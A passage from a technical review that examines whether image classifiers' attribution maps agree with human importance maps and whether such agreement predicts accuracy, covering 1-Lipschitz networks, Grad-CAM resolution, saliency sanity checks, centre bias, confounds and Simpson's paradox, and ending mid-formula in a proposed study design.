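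The limit means the gradient's length can't exceed 1. Scaled down to fit, the husky score becomes $0.55a + 0.83b$, and the face can shift it by only 0.55. If the network puts all its weight on the face, the face can shift the score by 1. Putting weight on the checkerboard now leaves less for something more useful.

Serrurier and colleagues combine this limit with a training objective from optimal transport, the branch of mathematics behind earth mover's distance. For two classes, the network minimises

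$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \nu}[f(x)] - \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mu}[f(x)] + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[(m - y f(x))_+\big]$$

where $\mu$ and $\nu$ are the images of the two classes, say cats and dogs, and $y$ is 1 for a cat and −1 for a dog. The first two terms push the average scores of the two classes apart. The last term penalises any answer that is wrong or that is right by less than a margin $m$, and $\lambda$ sets its weight.

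Without the last term, the largest gap a 1-Lipschitz function can achieve is the earth mover's distance between the classes. Moving the cat images onto the dog images with the smallest total distance pairs each cat with a dog. Serrurier and colleagues prove that, for the ideal solution to the full objective, the gradient at a cat image points along the straight line to its paired dog. The map therefore marks the pixels that must change to turn the cat into that dog, which is much closer to what people would call an important feature than a pattern of pixel noise.

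The proof covers an ideal solution for two classes. The researchers concede that moving along the gradient changes images less convincingly on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

They then tested the design on a ResNet50. Its gradient maps agreed with the ClickMe maps more than those of any unconstrained network in the comparison of more than 100 networks, including a ResNet50 that had learned directly from human maps. Thomas Fel, who worked on both this study and the ClickMe comparison, presents the result in his 2024 thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, as evidence that 1-Lipschitz networks come to agree with people without being trained to. But the constrained network's ImageNet accuracy was 67%, against 75% for an ordinary ResNet50. A constrained version with twice as many parameters had the highest agreement of all, but its accuracy was still only 70%. This is the opposite of what the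 2019 claim predicts for in-distribution accuracy.

Serrurier and colleagues suggest that high agreement means their networks are less likely to rely on misleading cues, but their measurements allow another explanation. They tested how faithful each map is to its network by replacing sets of pixels with either random noise or a fixed value, then correlating the pixels' total importance with the resulting drop in the network's score. The correlation would be close to 1 for a faithful map and about 0 for an uninformative one.

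| Attribution method | Hidden pixels | Constrained ResNet50 | Ordinary ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | random noise | 0.240 | 0.004 |
| Gradient | fixed value | 0.147 | 0.049 |
| Grad-CAM | random noise | 0.029 | 0.046 |
| Grad-CAM | fixed value | 0.048 | 0.068 |

With noise, the ordinary network's gradient map barely predicts which pixels matter to its score, so comparing that map with a human map reveals little about which features the network selects. The constrained network may agree more with people simply because the gradient describes it better. Under Grad-CAM, the ordinary network's maps are slightly more faithful than the constrained network's, so the ordinary network might have agreed more with people in a comparison based on Grad-CAM.

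Hiding pixels to compute these scores creates unnatural pictures. A constrained network responds more gradually to such changes, which could raise its score regardless of how good its map is. But the differences are large enough to cast doubt on any ranking that uses only gradients to compare ordinary and smoothed networks.

### The size of Grad-CAM's grid

Grad-CAM avoids noisy pixel gradients, but its resolution depends on how far the architecture shrinks the image before the last grid of features. For a 224×224 image, VGG's last grid is 14×14. The ResNet50 layout that Serrurier and colleagues used ends at 7×7, so each cell covers 32×32 pixels, four times the area of a VGG cell. Transformers vary too. Some keep the same grid of patches throughout, while others, including Swin, merge neighbouring patches between stages.

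Suppose people select a square that runs from pixel 24 to pixel 72 along each axis, and two networks both rely on exactly that square. A map that can only mark whole cells of 16 pixels must cover pixels 16 to 80, which gives an IoU of $48^2/64^2 \approx 0.56$. With cells of 32 pixels, it must cover pixels 0 to 96, and the IoU falls to $48^2/96^2 = 0.25$. Software usually blends neighbouring cells into a smooth map, which reduces the effect but doesn't restore the lost detail.

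A coarse grid can also raise agreement if people select large areas and the finer map is noisy, so no simple correction works for every network. Scoring fixed segments, as the 2019 study did, avoids the problem.

Thomas Fel inspected thousands of maps for his thesis and found that attribution methods form families. Plain and smoothed gradients tend to resemble each other, as do Grad-CAM and its variants, and occlusion methods, which hide parts of the image. For a ResNet50, occlusion methods produce mostly broad patches, while gradient maps contain a lot of fine detail. He recommends combining methods from different families. A ranking is better confirmed when a gradient method and an occlusion method agree on it than when two gradient methods do.

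### Testing methods on randomised networks

Some attribution methods produce much the same map whatever the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) devised two tests for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer starting from the output, and checked whether the map changed. In the other, they trained a network on shuffled labels and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. The maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed in these tests. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, still showed the outlines of objects after the later layers were randomised.

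An outline can look like a good explanation, because people also tend to select objects with clear edges. *Passive attention in artificial neural networks predicts human visual selectivity* compares network maps with data from 79 experiments and 7,810 participants, covering six kinds of task, such as recognising objects and searching for them. Guided backpropagation on relatively simple networks produced the maps that best predicted what the human measures had in common. Recognition experiments supported this result, so the maps probably mark regions useful to people. But because guided backpropagation is insensitive to the later layers, it can't show that a particular network makes its decisions in a human-like way.

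Later work explained part of the failure and found limits in the tests. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that most methods that modify the backward pass, including guided backpropagation, produce maps that are independent of the later layers, and explained mathematically why. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2023), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, showed that uninformative maps can easily do well on the randomisation test, because random noise changes completely each time. They also showed that strong responses in the early layers tend to keep their influence when later layers are randomised, so even a good method's map should change only partly. A method that fails the test is therefore suspect, but passing is weak evidence that a map is faithful, and the test is a poor way to rank methods.

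### Similar predictions, different maps

Even a faithful attribution method might give very different maps for networks that perform equally well. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026) studied this in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, using ratings of how authentic AI-generated pictures look. They used 1,367 pictures, each rated by 25 people, and removed illustrations and other pictures that weren't meant to look real.

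They used six pretrained networks: VGG-16, VGG-19, ResNet152, DenseNet161, EfficientNetB3 and one trained without labels using Barlow Twins. They left each network unchanged and added a small module that learned to predict the average human rating from the network's features. They trained ten versions of the module for each network, each with a different random starting point and data split. They then computed maps with Grad-CAM, LIME and a method that masks patches of several sizes.

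Several architectures predicted the ratings well, reaching about 80% of the noise ceiling. The VGG networks did so mostly by tracking technical image quality, which tends to correlate with authenticity. Among the other successful networks, the ten versions of each architecture usually gave similar maps, especially for EfficientNetB3 and Barlow Twins. But maps from different architectures generally agreed only weakly, even when the architectures predicted the ratings equally well.

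So success at a task doesn't determine the map. We should expect this mathematically, because two networks can give the same scores on every image in a finite test set and still respond differently to small changes in those images. The two versions of the husky network come close to doing this. Two networks' scores are guaranteed to match, up to a constant, if their gradients are the same at every possible image.

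The study can't show whether the architectures rely on different parts of a picture or whether the attribution methods distort the maps differently for each architecture. The stability within an architecture is also less impressive because all ten versions share the same unchanged network and differ only in the module on top. Retraining the whole network might produce more variation. Rating authenticity is also a different task from naming objects, for which the important regions may be more obvious. Re Depaolini and Hasson conclude that maps from successful models are weak evidence about how people make such judgements. The same caution applies to using one map per architecture as evidence that some architectures select features more like people do.

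### What would make a ranking credible

The most important check is to repeat the comparison with attribution methods from different families and report whether the networks keep the same order. In Morrison and colleagues' results, the rank correlation between the two orders is −0.4. Four networks are too few to give that correlation much weight, but it should be clearly positive if the ranking measures something about the networks.

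A study should also test whether each map is faithful to its network, for example by hiding the segments the map ranks as most important and checking that the network's class score falls more than when randomly chosen segments are hidden. If a map fails, the study should leave out that network's agreement score, because including it would count a failure of the explanation method as a difference between the network and people.

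A copy of each network with random weights is a useful baseline. If a trained network's agreement is 0.25 and its random copy's is 0.20, most of the score comes from the picture and the explanation method, and training adds only 0.05. Fel and colleagues used the average human map to control for the tendency to mark the centre, but that map involves no network, so it doesn't show how much of the agreement comes from training.

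The study should bring the maps to a common resolution, for example by averaging each one over the same segments, and report how it handled segments without a score. Training each architecture several times would show whether the differences between architectures are larger than the differences between runs of the same architecture.

Neither of the large comparisons with ClickMe maps, from 2022 and 2025, passes all of these checks, because both ranked the networks only by gradients. Nourelahi and colleagues used explanation methods from several families but didn't measure agreement with human importance maps.

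## Are people's selections a sound standard?

Agreement scores measure how far each network departs from the image parts that people select. This standard makes sense if people mark the parts they actually use and those parts identify the object well. In their 2019 study, Zhang and colleagues had workers guess objects from a few visible segments. Early on, the workers recognised more objects when the segments appeared in the order ResNet ranked them than in the order other people did. It is harder to test whether people use the parts they mark, and neither clicks nor eye movements fully record which parts they use.

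### The guessing game

The game used the 300 photographs from the ranking task. A worker saw one of a photograph's 50 segments and could make up to three guesses or uncover another segment. After 25 segments, the whole photograph appeared for three final guesses. The segments appeared in order of importance, according to either the combined human ranking or the SHAP scores of Inception, ResNet or VGG.

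Five workers played each photograph in each of the four orders, for a total of 6,000 rounds by 309 people. None of them had taken part in the ranking task, and each saw only one of the orders. They earned a small bonus for recognising an object from fewer segments than the other four workers, which gave them a reason to guess early.

| Order of segments | Images correct within 5 segments | Images correct overall | Average segments needed, easy images | Average segments needed, difficult images |
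|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 62 | 222 | 8.7 | 14.3 |
| People | 33 | 217 | 9.6 | 14.6 |
| Inception | 21 | 236 | 10.7 | 15.5 |
| VGG | 16 | 244 | 13.1 | 15.8 |

Within five segments, ResNet's order led to nearly twice as many correct images as the human order. If the two counts were independent samples of 300 images, the gap would be about 3.3 standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The human order's lead over Inception's is only about 1.7 standard errors. Over the whole game, VGG's order did best and the human order did worst.

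Comparing the orders image by image gives a closer result. Workers needed fewer segments with ResNet's order on 130 images and with the human order on 98. The human order beat Inception's by 126 images to 112 and VGG's by 127 to 114. Zhang and colleagues report that ResNet's advantage on easy images is significant against every other order, but their statistics match a test of three orders rather than four, so it isn't clear what the test included.

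### Did people leave out useful context?

Zhang and colleagues explain the result by arguing that people mark the object itself and leave out context that would help someone recognise it, such as the faces and hands in the kimono photograph. In the most extreme case, a photograph of a coil, workers typically needed two segments to recognise it in ResNet's order and more than 20 in any other order. Context doesn't always help, though. For one photograph of a boathouse, the human order began with the building and worked better than the networks' orders, which tended to begin with sky, river and grass.

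Context that people left out can't easily explain the whole gap. On easy images, people had selected 87% of ResNet's top five segments, so on average only about 0.65 of the five segments were outside the human selection. Inception agreed with people about as closely, with 0.55 outside, yet its ranking was less useful to them and led to a third as many correct images as ResNet's. Much of ResNet's advantage may therefore come from which of the commonly selected segments it put first.

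SHAP may also have an advantage as a way of ordering segments, because it gives a segment credit for what it adds to the others. Suppose a photograph has two segments of kimono fabric and one of a face. Shown alone, each fabric segment lets 30% of people guess "kimono", and the face lets 10% guess it. The two fabric segments together reach only 35%, because they show much the same thing. One fabric segment and the face reach 60%, and all three reach 65%. If we calculate SHAP values from these percentages, averaging what each segment adds when it appears first, second or third, we get

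$$\phi_{\text{face}} = \frac{0.10+0.30+0.30}{3} \approx 0.23, \qquad \phi_{\text{fabric}} = \frac{0.30+0.275+0.05}{3} \approx 0.21$$

A person who ranks segments by how strongly each one suggests a kimono would click two pieces of fabric and then the face, and 35% of players would know the answer after the first two segments. With the SHAP order, which starts with the face, 60% would know it.

The networks' SHAP values measure how much each segment contributes to a network's score, not to human guesses. Inception's and VGG's orders also came from SHAP and did no better than the human order early on, so SHAP alone doesn't explain ResNet's lead. But some of that lead could come from how SHAP ranks segments that show some of the same content.

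The overall totals are harder to interpret than the early ones because the human order became random after about 18 segments, while VGG's nearly complete SHAP ranking stayed informative for longer. Zhang and colleagues suggest this as one reason VGG's order led to the most correct classifications overall.

They also point out that they deliberately didn't ask the workers in the ranking task to help anyone guess, since nobody trains a classifier to do that either. With different instructions, the workers might have produced a better order for the game.

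### Are human selections the better features?

The guessing game weakens the case that people select the better features, at least for recognising objects in ImageNet photographs. ResNet's ranking differed from the human ranking in ways that made objects easier for people to recognise, so some disagreement with human selections can be a strength.

The context that helped was probably not a shortcut specific to the dataset. The workers hadn't trained on ImageNet, so a face could help them recognise a kimono only because they already knew that people wear kimonos. A watermark on most of the training set's kimono photographs would not have helped them. But using either the face or the watermark lowers a network's agreement score if people didn't mark it.

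The game measured how well people recognise ImageNet photographs, so it can't show which features would help a network on photographs from a different source. The object itself, which people tend to mark, could still be safer to rely on there. In the boathouse example, the sky and grass would fit many other labels.

### What people use and what they mark

Zhang and colleagues concede that people may use more context than they acknowledge. If so, people's clicks are an incomplete record of human feature selection, and a network that uses the same context would look less human-like than it is.

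How much context people mark depends on the category. In *Do humans and Convolutional Neural Networks attend to similar areas*, Müller, Dürschmidt and colleagues (2023) tested 25 people on 60 photographs of lighthouses, windmills, offices, dining rooms, deserts and wheat fields. The participants first sorted the photographs into these six categories while an eye tracker recorded their gaze. They then sorted them again while deliberately looking at the most relevant parts. In a third round, they outlined the relevant area with a mouse.

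The combined drawings of all 25 people covered an average of 14% of the picture for lighthouses and windmills, 74% for indoor scenes and 61% for landscapes. People mark wide areas when the category is a kind of place but mostly mark the object when it is an object, perhaps because they think the task is to point out whatever the label names. ImageNet consists mainly of objects, so its human maps are likely to contain little context, even where people use it.

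Eye tracking doesn't solve this problem. Müller and colleagues found that gaze matched a network's map less well than drawings did, although they had expected the reverse because context guides where people look. People can grasp the general layout of a scene without moving their eyes, and their gaze often reaches the relevant object on the first or second fixation. Context can therefore help someone find and recognise a lighthouse even if they never look directly at its surroundings. A more direct test would be to hide the surroundings and measure how much worse people become at recognising the object.

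### Clicks and drawings compared with gaze

Müller and colleagues compared the three kinds of human map with Grad-CAM maps from one network, a ResNet-152 that they had trained to recognise scenes. They kept the most important 5% of each map and calculated the Dice score:

$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\,|A \cap B|}{|A| + |B|}$$

Here $A$ and $B$ are the two selected areas. Because each covers 5% of the picture, the score is the share of one area that lies inside the other. Two areas placed at random would score about 0.05.

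| Maps compared | Objects | Indoor scenes | Landscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary gaze and network | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.13 |
| Deliberate gaze and network | 0.37 | 0.28 | 0.13 |
| Drawings and network | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
| Ordinary gaze and drawings | 0.57 | 0.36 | 0.17 |

On photographs of objects, the same network's agreement with people rises from 0.40 to 0.53 when their selections are measured by drawings instead of gaze. The drawings overlap with the same people's gaze by only 0.57, which is only slightly more than they overlap with the network. On landscapes, the drawings match the network no better than chance. Some people outlined all the sand in a desert and others outlined an arbitrary patch of it, so there was little consensus for a network to match.

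Correlating the complete maps produces a larger difference. Across all the photographs, the drawings correlated at 0.54 with the network's Grad-CAM maps and at 0.39 with the ordinary gaze maps. Drawings and Grad-CAM maps both cover wide areas, which may raise their correlation. Müller and colleagues doubt that this explains the whole difference, because drawings and gaze correlated more strongly on scenes and landscapes, where the areas they covered differed most in size.

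Part of the difference comes from things that attract the eye but don't help with the task. For example, people looked at boats near lighthouses but left them out of their drawings. This makes deliberate selection the cleaner measure for objects, though it may still miss context. The comparison of network maps with 79 human experiments, mentioned earlier, also supports using deliberate judgements. When photographs were masked with human maps, using a photograph's own map rather than another's improved network recognition more if the maps showed how informative people rated each part than if they showed gaze.

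Müller and colleagues always gave the three tasks in the same order, so familiarity with the photographs could have affected the later maps. Drawing an outline also differs from clicking on small parts. The results still show that the human measure can change a network's score a lot, but the size of the change may be different for ClickMe.

### Centre bias

Human maps tend to favour the middle of the picture, which researchers call centre bias. This is partly accurate, because photographers usually put the object there, but people also look at the centre out of habit. In the landscapes, Müller and colleagues found that fixations favoured the centre even when it contained nothing informative, while the Grad-CAM maps showed no sign of this bias.

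Because of centre bias, the average ClickMe map could score as well as or better than 42 of the 84 networks that Fel and colleagues compared, even though it is the same central blob for every image.

The comparison is slightly unfair to the networks, because their raw gradient maps are noisy and the fixed average map is smooth. A network could therefore score lower than the fixed map even if it relies on sensible parts of each photograph.

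Centre bias can also make two networks look equally human-like when they aren't. Suppose the fixed map and two networks' maps all correlate at 0.20 with the human maps. One network's maps correlate at 0.6 with the fixed map, and the other's don't correlate with it at all. A partial correlation can control for the centre, just as it can for ImageNet accuracy. For the network with the central maps, it is

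$$\frac{0.20 - 0.20 \times 0.6}{\sqrt{(1-0.20^2)(1-0.6^2)}} \approx 0.10$$

For the other network, it is still about 0.20. The second network has twice as much agreement that depends on the particular photograph as the first. Fel and colleagues don't adjust each network's score for the fixed map in this way.

### VGG16 as a partner

ClickMe players may have learned to start with the image parts that their partner, VGG16, recognised fastest. Like the attribution method, this could help explain why VGG16 did well for its accuracy in the 2022 comparison while VGG19 was close to chance in 2019. Zhang and colleagues collected their human rankings without using a network.

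There are reasons to think the effect is small. VGG16 learned from ImageNet and can presumably recognise many objects partly from their backgrounds, but ClickMe players still marked little of the background. Linsley and colleagues also report that ClickMe maps helped people recognise objects significantly more than maps of visually striking areas did. Maps that mostly reflected VGG16's peculiarities probably wouldn't help people that much, although outperforming maps of visually striking areas is a fairly weak test.

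The Clicktionary maps allow a better check because they come from pairs of people. If VGG16's role matters, VGG networks should agree with the ClickMe maps more than their Clicktionary scores would predict. The correlation of 0.77 between networks' scores on the two sets of maps leaves about 41% of the variation unexplained, so one family of networks could have an advantage without changing the overall pattern much.

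### How much does the human measure change the ranking?

The ranking of networks changes only moderately between the two clicking games, but it changes more with another kind of human data. DenseNet121 ranked first on the ClickMe maps, while BagNet33 ranked first on partly hidden photographs.

Current agreement scores are low enough to allow such changes. Suppose a network's map correlates at $a$ with one human map of a photograph, and that human map correlates at $c$ with another. The network's correlation $b$ with the other human map can be anywhere in the range

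$$ac - \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-c^2)} \;\le\; b \;\le\; ac + \sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-c^2)}$$

A network's low correlation with one human map is a poor guide to its correlation with another. DenseNet121's raw correlation with the ClickMe maps was about 0.25. If another human map correlated with the ClickMe map at 0.39, as gaze did with drawings, DenseNet121's correlation with that map could in principle be anything from −0.79 to 0.99. The six kinds of human map in the comparison with 79 experiments correlated with one another at between 0.14 and 0.86. Even if the two maps correlated at 0.86, the range would be −0.28 to 0.71. Real networks are unlikely to reach the extremes of these ranges.

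Agreement also depends on the choice of photographs. Müller and colleagues describe a 2021 eye-tracking study by van Dyck and colleagues, who showed images so briefly that people could fixate only once. Networks matched human gaze better on animate objects than on inanimate ones, perhaps because faces attracted people's attention. A test set with more animals could therefore raise agreement without any change in the networks.

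The finding that the most accurate networks aren't the closest to people is more robust than the position of any single network. It appeared in tests with ClickMe, Clicktionary and partly hidden photographs, though all three depend on clicks. Neither of the large ClickMe comparisons includes gaze, and Müller and colleagues tested only one network, so these studies can't show whether the most accurate networks also match people's gaze less closely.

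## Could other differences between the models produce the correlation?

Other differences between the models could easily produce the correlation. VGG19 differs from the two Inception networks in size, depth, input resolution, normalisation and training, and any of these could be a confound. If a modern training recipe correlated at 0.8 with both agreement and accuracy, and nothing else linked agreement to accuracy, the two would still correlate at 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64.

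### What differs between the three networks

Most of the details below come from the papers that introduced the networks. Simonyan and Zisserman describe VGG19. *Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) describes Inception-V3, and *Inception-v4, Inception-ResNet and the Impact of Residual Connections on Learning* (Szegedy, Ioffe and colleagues, 2016) describes Inception-ResNet-V2.

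| | VGG19 | Inception-V3 | Inception-ResNet-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters, millions | 143.7 | 23.9 | 55.9 |
| Depth, as Keras counts it | 26 | 159 | 572 |
| Input, pixels | 224×224 | 299×299 | 299×299 |
| Batch normalisation | no | yes | yes, except after additions |
| Residual connections | no | no | yes |
| Training algorithm | gradient descent with momentum | RMSProp | RMSProp |
| Label smoothing | no | 0.1 | not stated |
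| Augmentation | crops, flips, colour shifts, varied scale | not stated | not stated |

Batch normalisation rescales a layer's responses to a standard average and spread. Augmentation randomly alters the training images to make them more varied.

The depths come from the older Keras table, which Keras-contrib reproduces. They count layers without weights, such as activation layers, according to a copy of the Keras documentation on CoCalc. Zhang and colleagues describe VGG by its 19 layers with weights but give ResNet's depth as 572, so they count layers differently for the two networks.

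The accuracies in their model descriptions aren't comparable either. The 78.8% for Inception-V3 matches a test on one crop of each photograph, while the 82.2% for Inception-ResNet-V2 matches a test that averages the network's answers over 144 crops. With one crop, the two networks score 78.8% and 80.1%, and with 144 crops they score 81.1% and 82.2%. The gap is therefore a little over one percentage point when both networks are tested on the same number of crops, instead of 3.4.

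### Which differences could affect both agreement and accuracy?

The architecture papers measured accuracy but not agreement, so the possible effects on agreement below are hypotheses.

Batch normalisation is a strong candidate. According to the 2015 paper, adding it to the original Inception network cut the top-1 error from 29% to 26.8% with the same amount of computation. That is over a third of the 6.1-point gap between VGG19 and Inception-V3 on the older Keras page, though the effect on VGG could differ. Normalisation might also change the importance map. Zhang and colleagues describe SHAP as passing differences in activation through the network, so a layer that rescales activations could affect how much importance SHAP assigns to each segment.

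The final layers differ too. VGG19 ends with a 7×7 grid of features and gives every position separate weights, about 103 million in total. Its last three layers together hold 86% of the network's parameters. Inception-V3 instead averages its last 8×8 grid before the final layer. VGG19 can therefore learn to treat a husky's face differently at the centre and at the edge of a photograph, which could affect both its accuracy and its map.

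Augmentation could move agreement in either direction. Simonyan and Zisserman resized each training photograph so that its shorter side was between 256 and 512 pixels, then cropped a random 224×224 square. Varying the scale lowered VGG19's error from 26.9% to 25.5% at the same test scale. At the largest size, the crop covers only 19% of a square photograph. The network learns to use the fabric if the crop contains only kimono fabric, but it learns to use context if the crop contains only the wall behind the wearer, because the label is still "kimono".

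Input size and label smoothing seem to matter less for accuracy. With the amount of computation held constant, increasing the input from 151×151 to 299×299 pixels raised accuracy only from 76.4% to 76.6%. Label smoothing makes the training target slightly less certain:

$$q'(k) = (1-\epsilon)\,\delta_{k,y} + \frac{\epsilon}{K}$$

Here $\delta_{k,y}$ is 1 for the correct category and 0 for the others. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ and $K = 1000$ categories, the target is 0.9001 for the correct category and 0.0001 for each of the rest. Training with these targets improved accuracy by about 0.2 points. It also discourages very large gaps between the class scores that SHAP divides among the segments.

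Zhang and colleagues' results give little support to their suggestion that deeper networks with residual connections learn abstractions more like people's. Inception-V3 has no residual connections and less than a third of ResNet's depth by the Keras count, but it agrees with people at least as well as ResNet does on every measure.

The 2016 paper shows how to separate two of these factors, at least for accuracy, by comparing networks with and without residual connections at two levels of computation.

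| Top-1 error, one crop | Without residual connections | With residual connections |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller | Inception-V3: 21.2% | Inception-ResNet-V1: 21.3% |
| Larger | Inception-V4: 20.0% | Inception-ResNet-V2: 19.9% |

Residual connections change the error by only 0.1 points, while the larger size lowers it by 1.2 to 1.4 points. Szegedy and colleagues conclude that final accuracy depends mainly on size, though they matched the pairs only roughly. The 2019 study includes only the top-left and bottom-right networks, which differ in both size and residual connections. Measuring agreement for all four networks would be an easy way to separate the two effects.

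### Why related networks are not independent

Inception-V3 and Inception-ResNet-V2 have a lot in common. Szegedy, Ioffe and Vanhoucke worked on both papers. They trained the best versions of both networks with RMSProp and the same learning rate schedule, starting at 0.045 and multiplying by 0.94 every two epochs (passes through the training images). If something in this shared design produces human-like maps, both networks will have it, and the second network adds little new evidence.

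The same problem affects large comparisons. If $n$ networks come from families of $m$ members each, the number of independent networks that would provide the same evidence about a correlation is roughly

$$n_{\text{eff}} \approx \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\,\rho_A\,\rho_G}$$

where $\rho_A$ and $\rho_G$ measure how similar members of a family are in agreement and in accuracy, from 0 (no more than strangers) to 1 (identical). Suppose 84 networks came from 12 families of seven, and both similarities were 0.8. The 84 networks would then be worth about 17 independent ones. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.48 to be significant at the 5% level, compared with 0.21 for 84 independent networks.

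In Linsley and colleagues' comparison, the four networks that were more accurate than people on the relabelled ImageNet test all belong to one family, EVA. A trait peculiar to EVA could therefore be mistaken for a general property of networks that outperform people.

### How pooling families can reverse a relationship

Combining families of networks can reverse the relationship found within each family, which is known as Simpson's paradox. Here are invented results for three older and three newer networks.

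| Family | Agreement, % | Accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|
| Older | 20 | 72 |
| Older | 25 | 71 |
| Older | 30 | 70 |
| Newer | 40 | 80 |
| Newer | 45 | 79 |
| Newer | 50 | 78 |

Within each family, accuracy falls by one point for every five-point rise in agreement, a correlation of −1. Across all six networks, the correlation is +0.83. To see why, we can split the sum that determines the sign of the correlation into a part between families and a part within them:

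$$\sum (A-\bar A)(G-\bar G) = \underbrace{\sum_f n_f(\bar A_f-\bar A)(\bar G_f-\bar G)}_{240} + \underbrace{\sum_f\sum_{i \in f}(A_i-\bar A_f)(G_i-\bar G_f)}_{-20} = 220$$

Here $A$ is agreement, $G$ is accuracy, and $\bar A_f$ and $\bar G_f$ are their averages for family $f$, which has $n_f$ members. Within each family, accuracy falls as agreement rises, but the newer family is better on both measures, and that difference outweighs the trend within families.

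High agreement is a good basis for choosing among these six networks, but moving an older network along its family's trend towards higher agreement would make it less accurate. The two studies of shape bias found a similar reversal in real networks, where accuracy rose with shape bias across architectures but fell with it across training methods.

Pooling models with different architectures can also hide a positive relationship between agreement and accuracy. If transformers were more accurate than convolutional networks but had lower agreement, the pooled correlation could be negative even if agreement and accuracy rose together within each architecture. So the fall in agreement among the strongest networks doesn't show that agreement falls as accuracy rises within any one architecture.

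### Which design factors explain agreement?

Linsley and colleagues tested some of these factors with an analysis of variance. This method splits the variation in agreement into a part associated with each factor and a remainder, then compares them:

$$F_k = \frac{SS_k / d_k}{SS_{\text{rest}} / d_{\text{rest}}}$$

$SS_k$ is the variation associated with factor $k$, $SS_{\text{rest}}$ is the variation that no factor explains, and the $d$ terms adjust for the number of categories and networks. A large $F_k$ means that the factor explains more variation than expected by chance.

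They split the networks at the adversarially trained Wide ResNet-50, where the agreement curve turns, and analysed the less accurate and more accurate groups separately. The factors were ImageNet accuracy, network type (convolutional or transformer), number of layers, number of parameters, input size and training data (ImageNet only, a larger image collection, or internet images with text).

Training data and training methods were significantly related to agreement with the ClickMe maps among the less accurate networks, but not among the more accurate ones. The results for monkey neurons were similar. Before the turning point, ImageNet accuracy and the amount of training data were related to how well a network predicted the recordings, but after it, no design factor was.

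The first result matters most for the 2019 claim, because agreement rises with accuracy only among the less accurate networks. In that group, the training data and methods help explain agreement. They can also affect accuracy, so they are plausible confounds for that rise.

Linsley and colleagues interpret the results after the turning point as a sign that the strategies behind superhuman accuracy are unrelated to those of primate vision. Finding no effect could have other explanations. The strongest networks may have been trained too similarly for the effect of training to be visible. Transformers are also more likely to have many parameters and a huge training set, so it is hard to attribute the variation to one factor. The listed factors leave out augmentation, label smoothing and adversarial training, even though the network at the turning point was adversarially trained.

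The analysis also asks what explains agreement, which is a different question from whether agreement predicts accuracy when the other factors are constant.

### Changing one factor at a time

Researchers looking for other predictors of generalisation, such as the size of a network's weights, face the same problem. Jiang and colleagues (2020) dealt with it by training networks with systematically varied settings, such as depth and width. They then checked whether a predictor correctly ranked pairs of networks that differ in only one setting. Applied to agreement, the score for setting $k$ is

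$$\psi_k = \frac{1}{|P_k|}\sum_{(i,j) \in P_k} \mathrm{sign}(A_i - A_j)\cdot\mathrm{sign}(G_i - G_j)$$

where $P_k$ is the set of pairs that differ only in $k$. The score is 1 if the network with higher agreement is always the more accurate of the pair, and −1 if it never is. Averaging the scores over all settings prevents a predictor from succeeding just because it tracks depth.

Dziugaite and colleagues (2020) argued that an average can still hide failures, and that a good predictor should work even in the setting where it does worst. If agreement scored 0.8 when only depth changed, 0.7 for augmentation and −0.6 for adversarial training, the average would still be positive, at 0.3. But using agreement to choose between ordinary and adversarial training would usually mean picking the less accurate network.

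The −0.6 comes from real data, but it uses the box scores from Nourelahi and colleagues' study instead of agreement. In four of the study's five pairs of ordinary and adversarially trained networks, the version with the higher box score had the lower ImageNet accuracy, so ψ = (1 − 4)/5 = −0.6. For accuracy under attack, ψ is +0.6. Five pairs are too few for a firm conclusion, but they show why a claim about agreement needs to specify both the factor that changes and the kind of accuracy.

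### Comparing people and networks fairly

A good design also has to treat people and networks alike. *Five Points to Check when Comparing Visual Perception in Humans and Machines* (Funke, Borowski and colleagues, 2020) recommends isolating the property of interest, matching the experimental conditions, and distinguishing mechanisms that are necessary for a task from those that are only sufficient. It also recommends testing whether a result holds in other settings, and watching for the assumption that a machine must solve a task the way people do.

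A case study by Funke and colleagues shows how much the conditions matter. In earlier work, Ullman and colleagues had cropped and blurred photographs until people could barely recognise the object, then reduced them slightly further. Human recognition fell by 71 percentage points at that last step, while the networks' recognition fell by only 14. Because the crops had been selected using human recognition, this difference did not establish that networks are less sensitive to fine detail. When Funke and colleagues used a BagNet-33 to select crops from the same photographs, its confidence in the correct answer fell by 99 points, so it was just as sensitive as people, but to different details.

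Agreement studies have a similar imbalance, because they treat the human map as the standard. A fairer test would show both people and networks only the parts of an image that people select, then only the parts that the network selects, and measure how well each group recognises each version. People should also see the same crop as the network, at the same resolution. VGG19 and Inception-V3 take inputs of different sizes, so one human map may not be equally fair to both.

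Another case study shows that high accuracy does not imply a shared method. Funke and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 to tell closed outlines from open ones. It scored 99.95%, against 88% for people, but its accuracy dropped almost to chance when the lines changed colour or thickness. A BagNet-33, which uses only small image patches, reached nearly 90% without tracing whole outlines. It could detect the loose end of a short line, which indicated an open outline because the distracting lines in the training images were all longer. The ResNet-50 still did well on images where that trick failed, so it probably used another method. A study should therefore test more than one kind of altered image before concluding that two networks with similar maps will generalise similarly.

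### A decisive study

A decisive study would use one architecture, such as ResNet-50, and vary only the training. Three choices would give eight recipes: fixed or varied image scale, label smoothing or none, and ordinary or adversarial training. Training each recipe with 12 random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the images, would produce 96 networks. The analysis would then separate differences between recipes from differences between seeds:

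$$G_{rs} = \beta_0 + \beta_B\,\bar A_r + \beta_W\,(A_{rs} - \bar A_r) + \beta_I\, I_{rs} + u_r + e_{rs}$$

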